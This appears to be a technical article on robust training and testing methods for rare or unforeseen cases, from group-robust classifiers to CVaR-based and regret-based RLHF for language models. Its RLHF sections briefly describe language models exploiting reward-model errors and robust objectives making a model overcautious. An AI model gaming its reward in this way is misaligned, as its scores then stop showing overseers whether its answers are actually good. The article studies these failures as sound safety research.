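A group that makes up a share s of its class can change that class's accuracy by at most s. Ten of the 1,000 patients with the disease could change it by at most one percentage point, which is about the standard error of an 88% accuracy measured on 1,000 cases. Worst-class accuracy is therefore a sensible choice when a rare class is the main problem, but it isn't guaranteed to work for a small group nobody foresaw.

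### XRM

Pezeshki and colleagues designed XRM (cross-risk minimisation) to infer environments without group labels for training or tuning. It deliberately makes two networks more dependent on the shortcut:

1. Split the training data at random into two halves, and train one network on each.
2. For each example, check the prediction of the network that is not training on it.
3. If that network confidently predicts a different class, replace the example's label with the prediction. With two classes and a predicted probability p, do this with probability 2p − 1.
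4. Repeat the checks and replacements until training settles.
5. Put every example that either network gets wrong, judged by its original label, in one environment, and all the others in a second.

For example, if the network that was not trained on a particular image of a waterbird in a forest gives "landbird" a probability of 95%, the image's label has a 90% chance of changing to "landbird". The other network then learns to associate forests with landbirds and makes more of the same mistakes on the first network's examples. The developer chooses the networks' settings that leave the most labels different from the originals at the end of training.

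XRM also assigns the validation examples to environments, so the developer can train with Group DRO on the inferred groups and tune it by its accuracy on the worst of them. On the four datasets that Idrissi and colleagues used, this gave an average worst-group accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 80.5% for Group DRO with human group labels. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs without environment labels, XRM separated planes against blue skies and deer in green landscapes from less typical pictures of each.

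How well the inferred groups worked depended on the training method. Using them to subsample CivilComments gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.6%, compared with 71.1% for human labels and 65.4% for class labels alone.

XRM avoids using group labels by assuming that the shortcut is easier to learn than the feature the model should use. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption on coloured digits, where colour is easier to learn than shape. In the test images, the feature the model should not use matched the label only 10% of the time.

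| How often each feature matches the label in training | Trustworthy feature | Average-loss training | XRM with Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% |

XRM helped whenever shape was the reliable feature and did harm whenever colour was. The combined training data look the same within each pair of rows, so a developer could not tell from the data whether to use XRM. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the proof in *ZIN*.

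Counting changed labels does not solve the problem either, because the count measures how much the networks rely on an easy feature, not whether they should rely on it. Wrong labels could also raise the count, because a network that was not trained on a mislabelled image will often confidently predict a different label for it.

### Evidential alignment

Evidential alignment, the method that Ye and colleagues introduced, uses a model's uncertainty and needs no group labels for fitting or tuning. After ordinary training, the researchers refit the last layer so that it produces an amount of evidence for each class, which is zero or more. With K classes, they calculate

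probability of a class = (its evidence + 1) / (total evidence + K)

uncertainty u = K / (total evidence + K).

With evidence of 8 for "landbird" and 0 for "waterbird", the probability of "landbird" is 9/10 and the uncertainty is 0.2. With no evidence for either, the probabilities are equal and the uncertainty is 1. A penalty discourages the model from producing more evidence than necessary.

Ye and colleagues then refit the last layer again, drawing equally from each class. An example has a weight of 1 if the model got it right and u if it got it wrong. Because u cannot exceed 1, their formula never gives an error more weight than a correct answer, and it gives a confident error much less, although they describe it as giving errors more weight. The low weight on confident errors may limit the damage from wrong labels, but it also applies to a waterbird in a forest that the model confidently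 calls a landbird.

They fitted the last layer on half of the validation data and used the other half to choose the settings with the best worst-class accuracy. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.2%, almost as high as the 92.9% for deep feature reweighting, which used group labels. The gap was larger on CelebA (84.4% compared with 88.3%).

Differences in the validation data may explain much of this. Backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced, so drawing equally from each class also balances all four groups. In CelebA's validation set, only 6% of blond people are men, so blond men remain a small minority even after the classes are balanced.

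The balance in Waterbirds also makes worst-class accuracy more informative. If a model is right about 60% of waterbirds on land and 96% of those on water, its accuracy on the waterbird class is 78%. With the training proportions, it would be 94%, and its weakness on land would be easy to miss.

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, the researchers were able to tune POTER on Waterbirds using average validation accuracy, but they expect this to work when the validation data are representative of the test data.

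Ye and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the worst group's error. It adds two terms:

(reweighted training error) / (smallest weight of any group) + √((D + ln(G/δ)) / 2n).

Here G is the number of groups, n is the size of the smallest one, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and D measures how far the trained model has moved from a starting assumption. With four groups and δ = 5%, the second term is at least 20 percentage points for a group of 56 and at least 66 points for a group of five, even if D is zero. The first term depends on the weight the smallest group received, which a developer cannot check without knowing who is in that group.

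## What happens to cases missing from the training data?

A training algorithm can give weight to a group of only five examples, but a case missing from the data has no term in the sum that DRO minimises. A model could have zero loss on every training example, and therefore a training CVaR of zero at every level, and still be wrong about every case of a kind missing from the data.

The chi-squared version and most related versions have the same limit. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that researchers usually restrict the adversary to distributions made up of the observed data points. The CVaR bound for the whole population covers cases that the sample missed, but a bound calculated from the sample does not. The other two families of methods also fail to cover missing cases, because error upweighting needs an example that the first model gets wrong,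 and a method that infers groups needs examples to put in them.

A rare kind of case may be missing from the training data by chance. If it makes up a share p of the population, the chance that n random examples include none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). With 100,000 examples, a one-in-100,000 case has about a 37% chance of not appearing, a 37% chance of appearing once and a 26% chance of appearing more than once. The developer would need about 300,000 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one.

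Now suppose there are 1,000 such kinds of case. On average, about 370 of them will be missing from the data, and the developer won't know which. Each is very rare, but together they make up about 0.37% of the model's future cases, or roughly one in 270.

### Tests with unseen attributes and combinations

In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues tested data balancing when the main problem was attributes missing from the training data. Balancing the data used to learn the network's features lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points compared with average-loss training, as did balancing the data used to train the classifier.

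The theory predicts this result, but the experiment was a weak test of it. On two of the three datasets with unseen attributes, ImageNetBG and Living17 (photographs of animals), three methods that weight the classes by size scored exactly the same as average-loss training, presumably because the classes were already equal in size. A few other methods did somewhat better on Living17, where the best scored 33.1% and average-loss training scored 27.7%.

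In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) built a sharper test from MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The model must recognise the object's shape. It sees every shape and every colour in training, but each shape appears in only some of the six colours. The test images cover all combinations equally.

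| Colours per shape in training | Share of combinations seen | Average-loss training | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Logit correction | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 31.3% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 45.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 61.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 94.6% | 98.1% |

The second column gives the score of a model that gets every familiar combination right and every new one wrong. Most results are close to that score. Group DRO did no better than average-loss training, even though it used the group labels. Logit correction, which adjusts a model's outputs for how often each label occurs with each shortcut, was the only clear exception among the existing methods, and it helped only when a single colour per shape was missing.

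Tsirigotis and colleagues' own method, uLA, also adjusts the outputs, but it begins with self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without labels. If uLA was right about all the familiar combinations, it recognised about 39% of the new ones with two colours per shape and 61% with three. They attribute the improvement to the pretraining, which used only images from the training set, so the network had not seen the missing combinations at that stage either.

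Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, worked out when a model can reach an unseen combination. They assume that each attribute makes its own separate contribution to the log-probability of an image, apart from a constant. The missing group then follows from the other three:

waterbird on land = waterbird on water + landbird on land − landbird on water.

For example, if three groups are centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1), the same sum puts the fourth at (−1, −1). The researchers proved that, under their assumption, a model can extend to exactly the combinations that sums like this can reach. Three attributes of 100 values each make a million combinations, and by the researchers' formula, training on about 30,000 random ones gives a 95% chance that the model can extend to all the rest.

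The CRM method was tested by deleting one group at a time from the training and validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy with all groups present, followed by its average across the deletions.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3% → 43.0% | 87.3% → 42.3% | 86.0% → 78.7% |
| CelebA | 52.0% → 39.0% | 91.0% → 67.8% | 89.0% → 81.8% |
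| MultiNLI | 68.0% → 7.5% | 57.0% → 34.3% | 74.7% → 58.7% |

On Waterbirds, deleting a group from the training data eliminated Group DRO's advantage. CRM kept most of its accuracy, but it needs a label for every attribute of every training example, and each attribute value must occur somewhere in the data. For example, it can handle a waterbird on land if the training images include waterbirds and land separately, but it can't handle a bird against snow if no training image contains snow.

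### Letting the adversary move the examples

Wasserstein DRO lets the adversary move training examples to nearby inputs that nobody has observed, instead of only reweighting them. A cap on the Wasserstein distance, called the radius, limits these moves. The distance comes from optimal transport, the calculation that POTER uses to compare training images with its reference set. In the simplest version, it is the share of the data that moves multiplied by how far it moves. With a radius of 0.01, the adversary can move 1% of the data by a distance of 1, or 0.1% by a distance of 10.

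*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes of the radius. At zero, the method minimizes average loss. When the radius is large enough, the adversary can put all the probability on the single worst input that the developer considers possible.

There is some evidence that Wasserstein DRO helps with rare events in planning problems. In simulations with yes-or-no uncertainties, *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) found that it led to much lower costs than optimising for the average of the sample, and that its results varied less from one sample to another. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found that Wasserstein DRO produced more realistic worst cases than an adversary limited by a divergence.

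The method assumes that new cases are close to old ones, by a measure of distance that the developer must choose. In classification, developers often also assume that a small change to an input does not change its correct label. A dark traffic signal differs from a lit one in only a few pixels, but a car should respond to it differently. If the data contain only lit signals, training a model to give the same answer for all nearby images could make it worse at dark ones.

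Even if the new cases are within the radius, the guarantee is about the average, so the model could still be wrong about all of them if they are rare.

### When a known minority changes

Sometimes the overseers have named a group but have not foreseen how it will change, and their few examples may show only some of its members. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, combined Group DRO with a Wasserstein limit for this situation. Their adversary can change each group's weight and also move the examples within each group.

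The method measures distance in the features that feed a network's last layer. For each training example, it shifts these features in the direction that raises the loss, by at most ε/√n, where n is the size of the example's group. The limit for the smallest Waterbirds group is therefore about eight times that for the largest. The network then trains on the shifted features, with more weight on the groups that have the highest losses.

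Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group in each of three datasets so that its test images differed from its training images. In Waterbirds, that group is waterbirds on land, which were waterfowl such as mallards in training and seabirds such as gulls in the test. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after each change.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training → in the test | Group DRO | Hierarchical method |
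|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Upright → rotated by 90° | 73.1% → 65.9% | 73.6% → 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | Waterfowl → seabirds | 94.1% → 91.7% | 95.1% → 93.7% |
| CelebA | Without glasses → with glasses | 89.3% → 59.8% | 90.4% → 72.1% |

The corrected labels affect this comparison because the original Waterbirds data label three landbird species, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. With the original labels, Group DRO scored only 90.6% on the unchanged dataset, so it seemed to do better after the change.

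On CelebA, Group DRO lost almost 30 points when blond men wore glasses, although glasses have nothing to do with hair colour. The hierarchical method lost 18 points, which is better but still a large drop for such an ordinary change. Standard Wasserstein DRO did worse than the hierarchical method on both Waterbirds and CelebA at every radius the researchers tried. They explain that the standard method uses one radius for all groups and doesn't allow for a rare group becoming common.

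The developer has to choose ε without knowing what the change will be. Jo and colleagues arrange each group's examples along a line by similarity, hold out the fifth at each end in turn, and choose the ε that works best for the smallest group. Among waterbirds, those at one end mostly had long beaks and those at the other mostly had short ones. This is a sensible way to imitate a change, but it assumes that a group's future members will differ from current ones in much the same way as current ones differ from each other. It also needs group labels for the training data.

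### Broader pretraining

A developer can also start from a model already trained on a much larger and more varied dataset. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, explain why this could help with absent cases in particular. Suppose a feature is zero in every training example for a task. In a linear model, training changes the parameters only in directions spanned by the training inputs, so this feature's parameter keeps its starting value. The model's response to the feature will therefore be random if that value was random, but may be useful if the value came from pretraining.

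In logistic regression, when the training loss has a minimum, the task's data alone provably determine how the trained model behaves on combinations of the training inputs. The starting point determines the rest of its behavior. Pretraining can therefore change how the model handles directions absent from the task's data, but it can't remove a shortcut that those data teach.

Experiments with image networks mostly agree. They compared a pretrained model with one trained from scratch that was equally accurate on ordinary data, and measured how much better the pretrained model did on changed data. Pretraining gave a clear advantage when the test images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down, but almost none when a familiar tint no longer matched the label.

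This seems to conflict with SubpopBench, where more pretraining greatly raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset that has a shortcut but is not missing any groups. The difference may be partly because Yang and colleagues did not adjust for ordinary accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also mention an argument that pretrained models can learn more from the few examples that go against a shortcut.

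The two kinds of remedy can work together. On satellite images, pretraining and last-layer retraining corrected largely different mistakes, and using both gave the largest gain. On CelebA, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on 64 images of women, some original and some copies with edited hair colour. This model was more robust than the same pretrained model fine-tuned on the whole dataset. However, the researchers had to know which feature should matter before they could edit the images.

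A case can also seem to be missing from the training data when pretraining included it. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, does well on drawings and paintings, which researchers had taken as evidence that it copes with unfamiliar styles. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained one CLIP model on 57 million web images with such pictures removed, and another on 57 million random web images. The two were about equally accurate on photographs (39.7% and 37.0%), but on drawings, paintings and similar pictures, the model trained without them scored 17.8% and the other 39.6%.

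More than half of the second model's accuracy on these pictures therefore seems to depend on having seen others like them. The relative drop was about the same with 4 million images as with 57 million, so more photographs alone would probably not close the gap. They still help somewhat, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) likewise warns that models pretrained on web data have probably already seen most of the "new" domains in standard tests.

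Results from 2026 differ by field. In *nnFoundation* (2026), pretraining on many kinds of radiology scan improved how well models outlined structures in scans from other sites, scanners and patient populations. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine models for data in tables, all of which lost accuracy when the population changed. Those pretrained on real data did best on the new population, but only because they were more accurate to begin with. Their accuracy fell about as much as that of the other models. Patients from the new population still benefit from the higher accuracy.

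All of this assumes that the new case resembles something in the pretraining data. Scans from 2018 include many kinds of pneumonia but not COVID-19, and nobody could have checked in 2018 whether those kinds resembled it closely enough. Something other than the inputs may also change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when its goals or the way people interact with it change.

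## Do robust objectives protect unforeseen cases in language models?

An open-ended question to a chatbot usually has no single correct answer, so training needs another way to measure how good a reply is. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Have a language model write several answers to each prompt, and ask people which they prefer.
2. Train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the preferred answers.
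3. Train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

The usual reward model turns scores into preferences with the formula

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

A lead of one point therefore means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

The third step normally maximises the average score, so slightly better ordinary answers can make up for a few terrible ones. A robust objective instead raises the average score of the worst fraction α of answers. This is CVaR again, applied to low scores rather than high losses.

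### Rare prompts and rare answers

A classifier usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model picks its words partly at random. A language model can fail because a prompt is rare, but also because random sampling occasionally produces a bad answer to an ordinary prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that current safety evaluations focus on finding the inputs that lead to harmful answers.

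Suppose two models each give a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. Model A always gives one to a particular 0.1% of prompts and never to any others. Model B has a 0.1% chance of giving one to any prompt. The table shows the share of harmful answers that four objectives would measure, with α = 10%.

| What the objective measures | Model A (rare prompts) | Model B (rare answers) |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
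| Worst tenth of the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.1% | 1% |
| Worst tenth of all answers, pooled over prompts | 1% | 1% |
| All answers to the worst tenth of prompts | 1% | 0.1% |

An objective applied to each prompt separately gives rare prompts no more weight than training on the average loss does. Pooling the answers across prompts covers both kinds of failure, but only for prompts in the training data.

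### Raising the worst answers to each prompt

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the objective in the second row, so their method addresses rare answers rather than rare prompts. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, and a small network estimates the cutoff below which the worst fraction α of scores fall. Training then makes answers that score below the cutoff less likely.

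This method trains a single model that takes α as a setting, whereas earlier methods trained a separate model for each α. A developer can therefore make the model more cautious for medical advice than for creative writing. The model was trained at five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at values in between.

Their main experiments used a language model with only 70 million parameters. The table compares the new method with an earlier one that trains models at a fixed α. Higher scores mean safer answers in the harm task and more positive reviews in the film task.

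| Fraction of answers used in training | Harm task, worst 20% | Harm task, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the harm task, training on the worst tenth improved the worst answers without making the rest worse. On film reviews there seemed to be a trade-off, but the scores varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.25) that a difference of 0.10 is weak evidence.

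The smallest α in training was 0.1, which is large for a safety problem. An answer that occurs once in 1,000 samples makes up only 1% of the worst tenth. The algorithm also can't learn from such an answer until it samples one, and if it draws eight answers to a prompt, the chance of getting at least one is 0.8%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not solve how to choose α, and that no field using CVaR seems to have an accepted procedure for it.

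### Controlling the whole distribution of costs

Safe RLHF trains two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

The condition comes from stochastic dominance. One model's costs dominate another's in the safe direction if, for every cost level, its answers are no more likely than the other's to exceed that level. We can check this by ranking each model's answers from lowest to highest cost and comparing the costs at each rank. The ranking pools answers to all prompts, so the method can address both rare prompts and rare answers.

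Full dominance is hard to enforce, so the training method, RAD, requires the total improvement over the starting model to reach a target κ. This total counts reductions in cost and ignores increases. Suppose the starting model's four answers cost 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the new model's cost 0, 1, 2 and 12. The reductions of 2, 3 and 4 average 2.25 over the four answers, which meets a target of 2, even though the highest cost has risen from 8 to 12.

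The guarantee allows for this. For any chosen weighting of the places in the ranking,

new model's weighted cost ≤ starting model's weighted cost − κ + weighted cost increases.

If a developer puts all the weight on the highest-cost answers, the weighted cost becomes CVaR. The new model in the example would then fail, because its highest-cost answer has not improved.

Chittepu and colleagues tested several weightings on a three-billion-parameter model. The cost model classified 55% of the starting model's answers as safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after RAD with the CVaR weighting. RAD with equal weights reached 92%, so the gain came from emphasising the tail and not from using the whole distribution. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version's answers were less helpful according to the reward model and, on average, slightly more harmful according to the cost model.

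The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. An independent language model judged the CVaR version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. A weighting that rises exponentially towards the most harmful answers did better, with answers judged less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 28.0% of prompts and more harmful on 19.9%.

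### Searching for bad answers

Ordinary training lowers the probability of a bad answer directly only when the model happens to produce it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad answers and so learns less about avoiding them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this by training a second language model to find them. Their method, RePULSe, repeats four steps:

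1. Draw answers from the main model and train it to raise the average score, as usual.
2. Draw answers from the second model, which learns to write low-scoring answers that the main model might also give.
3. Weight these answers so that they represent a target distribution proportional to (main model's probability) × e^(−β × score).
4. Lower the main model's probability of giving them.

For example, suppose the main model gives a good answer with a score of 5 in 99.9% of cases and a bad one with a score of −5 in the other 0.1%. With β = 1, the bad answer makes up about 96% of the target distribution. If the second model learns to write the bad answer, it can therefore appear in nearly every training sample instead of one in 1,000.

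In a small test, the researchers had a model complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two word fragments, which let them calculate exactly how likely the completion was to contain a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard training reduced this probability quickly, then barely reduced it further. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average score from a toxicity classifier. The word list was separate from that classifier, so the result did not depend on the classifier alone.

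Zhao and colleagues also trained models with 135 million and about one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some designed to provoke bad answers. At low rates of bad answers, RePULSe balanced those rates against average performance better than the other methods did, although it updated the main model only half as often. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with adversarial text, but that test used only ten prompts.

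In these larger experiments, an answer counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a threshold, and the researchers acknowledge that their thresholds missed some undesirable answers. They also expect the search to be harder when the starting model rarely gives bad answers, because the second model then has little to learn from. A developer would most need the search in that situation. The method only works on the prompts it is given, so it does not search for rare ones.

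### Worst-case regret

A different kind of robust training lets the adversary change the scores instead of selecting bad answers. It prepares for errors in the reward model, but can make the language model too cautious. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) propose minimising regret, which is

the best average score any model could have achieved under the changed scores − this model's average score under the same scores.

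Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with scores of 3 and 2, and the adversary can change the scores by a total of 2. Standard DRO maximizes the worst-case average score. The adversary lowers the score of whichever answer the model gives more often, so the worst-case average is highest when the model gives each answer half the time.

Under the regret method, the model gives the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. If the adversary adds 2 to that answer's score, the best possible average is 5 and the model gets 4.25. If the adversary adds 2 to the other answer's score, the best possible average is 4 and the model gets 3.25. The regret is 0.75 in both cases. If the model gave each answer half the time, the regret could reach 1.5.

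The regret method adds a bonus to the scores of answers that score well but have a low probability. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 500 million parameters and measured its improvement with a separate, larger reward model. The highest average improvement during training was 1.43 with the regret method, 1.27 and 1.20 with two standard RLHF algorithms, and 0.79 with standard DRO. Less caution therefore improved the average score, but the experiment did not measure rare failures.

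The researchers also proved that, for a given prompt, the regret method does at least as well as standard DRO if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, even when its scores are inaccurate. The proof doesn't cover an unrecognised harm, because the reward model then ranks a harmful answer above a safe one. If the harmful answer is also uncommon, the regret method may give it a bonus.

### Training with known groups

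Fodeh and colleagues used STaR-DRO, which does not need a reward model, to train models to label messages between patients and clinicians. People had labelled the correct output for each training message, and the nine main categories of communication served as the groups.

The method finds groups whose losses stay high by keeping a running average of each group's loss, so one unusual batch has little effect. It also limits how much extra weight a group can get. For example, if the adversary puts a third of its weight on one of nine groups and the multiplier cannot exceed 10, that group's training weight rises by a factor of about 4.2.

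On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, STaR-DRO reduced validation loss on all nine groups compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest reduction, from 0.496 to 0.247, was in a category for patients' partnership behaviours, which was the second most common, with 839 labels. The rarest category had 26. Across all models tested, loss fell in 70 of 72 combinations of model and group.

These results are broader than those from methods without groups, but they depended on a lot of human knowledge. The research team first labelled 100 messages together to agree on the categories, then two trained annotators separately labelled another 650. A dangerous kind of message that was spread across the nine categories would not have had its own weight.

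### Harms that the reward model does not recognise

The RLHF methods above do not need a list of harms, but they do need the reward or cost model to give harmful answers a bad score. A harmful answer that gets a good score never enters the tail that training is supposed to improve.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to medical questions. Ten are rude and score 2, 88 are ordinary and score 7, and two politely recommend a dangerous combination of medicines and score 9. With α = 10%, CVaR training concentrates on the rude answers. If it eliminates them and their probability spreads evenly over the other 90, the average score of the worst tenth rises from 2 to 7, but the share of dangerous answers also rises, from 2% to 2.2%.

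Training on the average score could be worse, because it favours an answer with a score of 9 over one with a score of 7, while CVaR treats all answers above the cutoff alike. But a developer using CVaR sees no sign that anything is wrong. The bound from supervised learning still holds, so no group that makes up at least a tenth of the answers can have an average score below CVaR, but this doesn't limit how much harm the answers do.

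The other methods have the same limitation. Stochastic dominance compares costs that a model has estimated, and RePULSe searches for answers with low scores, so both could work perfectly and still leave the dangerous advice in place.

Classifiers have a similar problem when their loss doesn't reflect how harmful a mistake is, but a wrong diagnosis still contradicts its label, whereas in RLHF the score can be wrong about whether there is a mistake at all. Optimising the score also tends to make this error worse, because the language model moves towards answers unlike those that people compared, and the reward model is less reliable on them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the method whose training score peaked highest (2.90) had the second-lowest score from the separate reward model (0.87).

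A robust objective can also increase the effect of errors in the human comparisons. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) points out that because CVaR puts extra weight on the worst outcomes, it amplifies any corrupted feedback about them.

An independent judge can reveal some of these failures. Liu and colleagues used another language model to compare answers, and its comparisons broadly matched their main results. This makes it less likely that their method merely exploited one scoring model, but a harm that neither model detects would still go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues also recommend human evaluation, which would likewise miss harms the evaluators do not know about.

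### Can several reward models fill the gap?

One reply is to use several reward models and be cautious when they disagree. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that the main ways of combining their scores are closely related. They start with an adversary that can give more weight to the pessimistic reward models but pays a penalty for doing so. The resulting score is

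−β · ln(mean of e^(−score/β) over the reward models).

This is the mean score when β is very large, and it becomes the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

The table applies three of these rules to invented scores from ten reward models.

| Answer | Scores from the ten models | Mean | Formula with β = 2 | Lowest score |
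|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but plain | All give 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful, recognised by two models | Eight give 5, two give −5 | 3 | −1.8 | −5 |
| Harmful, recognised by none | All give 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean score is higher for the harmful answer than for the safe one even when two of the ten models detect the harm. The cautious rules correct this, so a harm can enter the tail when only a minority of the models detect it, but no rule helps when all ten miss it.

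How often that happens depends on how different the models are. If each had an independent 50% chance of missing a harm, all ten would miss it about one time in 1,000. But if the people who compared the answers did not know about the harm, models trained on those comparisons may all miss it for the same reason. Hahami and colleagues note that such groups of reward models can share failures, and that pessimism is only as useful as the uncertainty estimate behind it. With five models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

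The practical evidence is mixed. Earlier studies found that combining reward models cautiously reduced the exploitation of their errors. But in experiments by Wang and colleagues, the highest improvement was 0.94 when averaging several reward models and 1.00 when subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Both did worse than the standard algorithms with a single reward model. The experiments measured average quality, though, so they don't show whether the combinations prevented more rare harms.

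Robust training can also account for differences between the people who supplied the comparisons and the people who will use the model. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, let an adversary change the distribution of the preference data and report better results than earlier methods on unseen mixtures of preferences. This could help if a few raters noticed a harm that most overlooked. But the versions that only reweight comparisons can't help if no comparison reveals the harm.

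A stronger form of the reply is that uncertainty can be high even when no model detects the harm. If an answer is unlike anything in the comparisons, different models may give it very different scores, or a single model designed to estimate uncertainty may give it a high estimate. A cautious rule would then avoid the answer because it is unfamiliar. The rule could protect against some unforeseen cases, but it would also avoid unfamiliar answers that are good.

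Using disagreement among reward models to detect bad answers works less well when a harmful answer looks familiar. Advice to combine two common medicines can closely resemble hundreds of answers that people rated highly. If doctors discover the harmful interaction only after the raters have finished, the reward models may all give the advice similarly high scores.

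## Can protection be checked before deployment?

To decide whether to release a model trained with one of these methods, a developer can test it on random cases and count the failures. Suppose it passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. The developer can therefore put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this limit.

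A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would fail about a million times in a billion uses. To bring the upper limit on expected failures down to one in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

The limit for a single group is much weaker. About 30 of the 3,000 tests would come from a group that makes up 1% of cases, so the model's failure rate on that group could still be about 10%. The tests would contain on average only 0.3 examples of a one-in-10,000 case, with a 74% chance of containing none, so the model could fail on every such case and still pass. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) warns that people use language models so much that events developers could almost never observe in testing will happen after release.

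The calculation also assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases after release. A system that passed 3,000 tests on X-rays from 2018 could still fail at any rate on patients with COVID-19.

### The worst group of a given size

Developers can get more out of the same test data by looking for the group on which the model does worst. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, do this for a finished model. The developer chooses some attributes, such as age and race, and a minimum group size α. The check covers every group of at least that size that depends only on those attributes:

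1. Collect test cases that played no part in training, and split them into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit a second model that predicts the original model's loss from the attributes.
3. On the second part, average the highest fraction α of the predicted losses.
4. Use the actual losses to correct this average for errors in the second model's predictions.

The result estimates the CVaR of the expected loss, which Duchi and colleagues used as a training objective. CVaR is easier to use for testing than for training, because the network has not already fitted the test cases.

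Li and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied significantly among combinations of age and race, and checking by age and by race separately can miss such variation. For this dataset they suggest α = 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

A developer who can't settle on α can instead choose the highest acceptable loss and calculate the smallest group size for which the model stays within it. Suppose a model's expected error rate is 2% for 60% of patients, 5% for another 30% and 20% for the last 10%. The error rate is then 20% for the worst tenth of patients, 12.5% for the worst fifth and 10% for the worst 30%. If a hospital accepts an error rate of at most 10%, the model meets that limit for every group that makes up at least 30% of patients, but not for all smaller groups.

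Someone still has to choose the right attributes. If the hospital uses only age and sex, the check may not single out patients without a chest drain. The hospital could use the X-ray itself, but the second model would then have to learn which X-rays the original model gets wrong, which is difficult if the test data contain only a few examples of the problem.

### Looking for patterns in the errors

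The radiologist noticed the missing chest drains by reviewing a model's mistakes. Error-clustering tools automate part of this work. They represent each test case by a network's features, group similar cases, and show a person examples from the groups with the most errors. The person then has to work out what the examples have in common.

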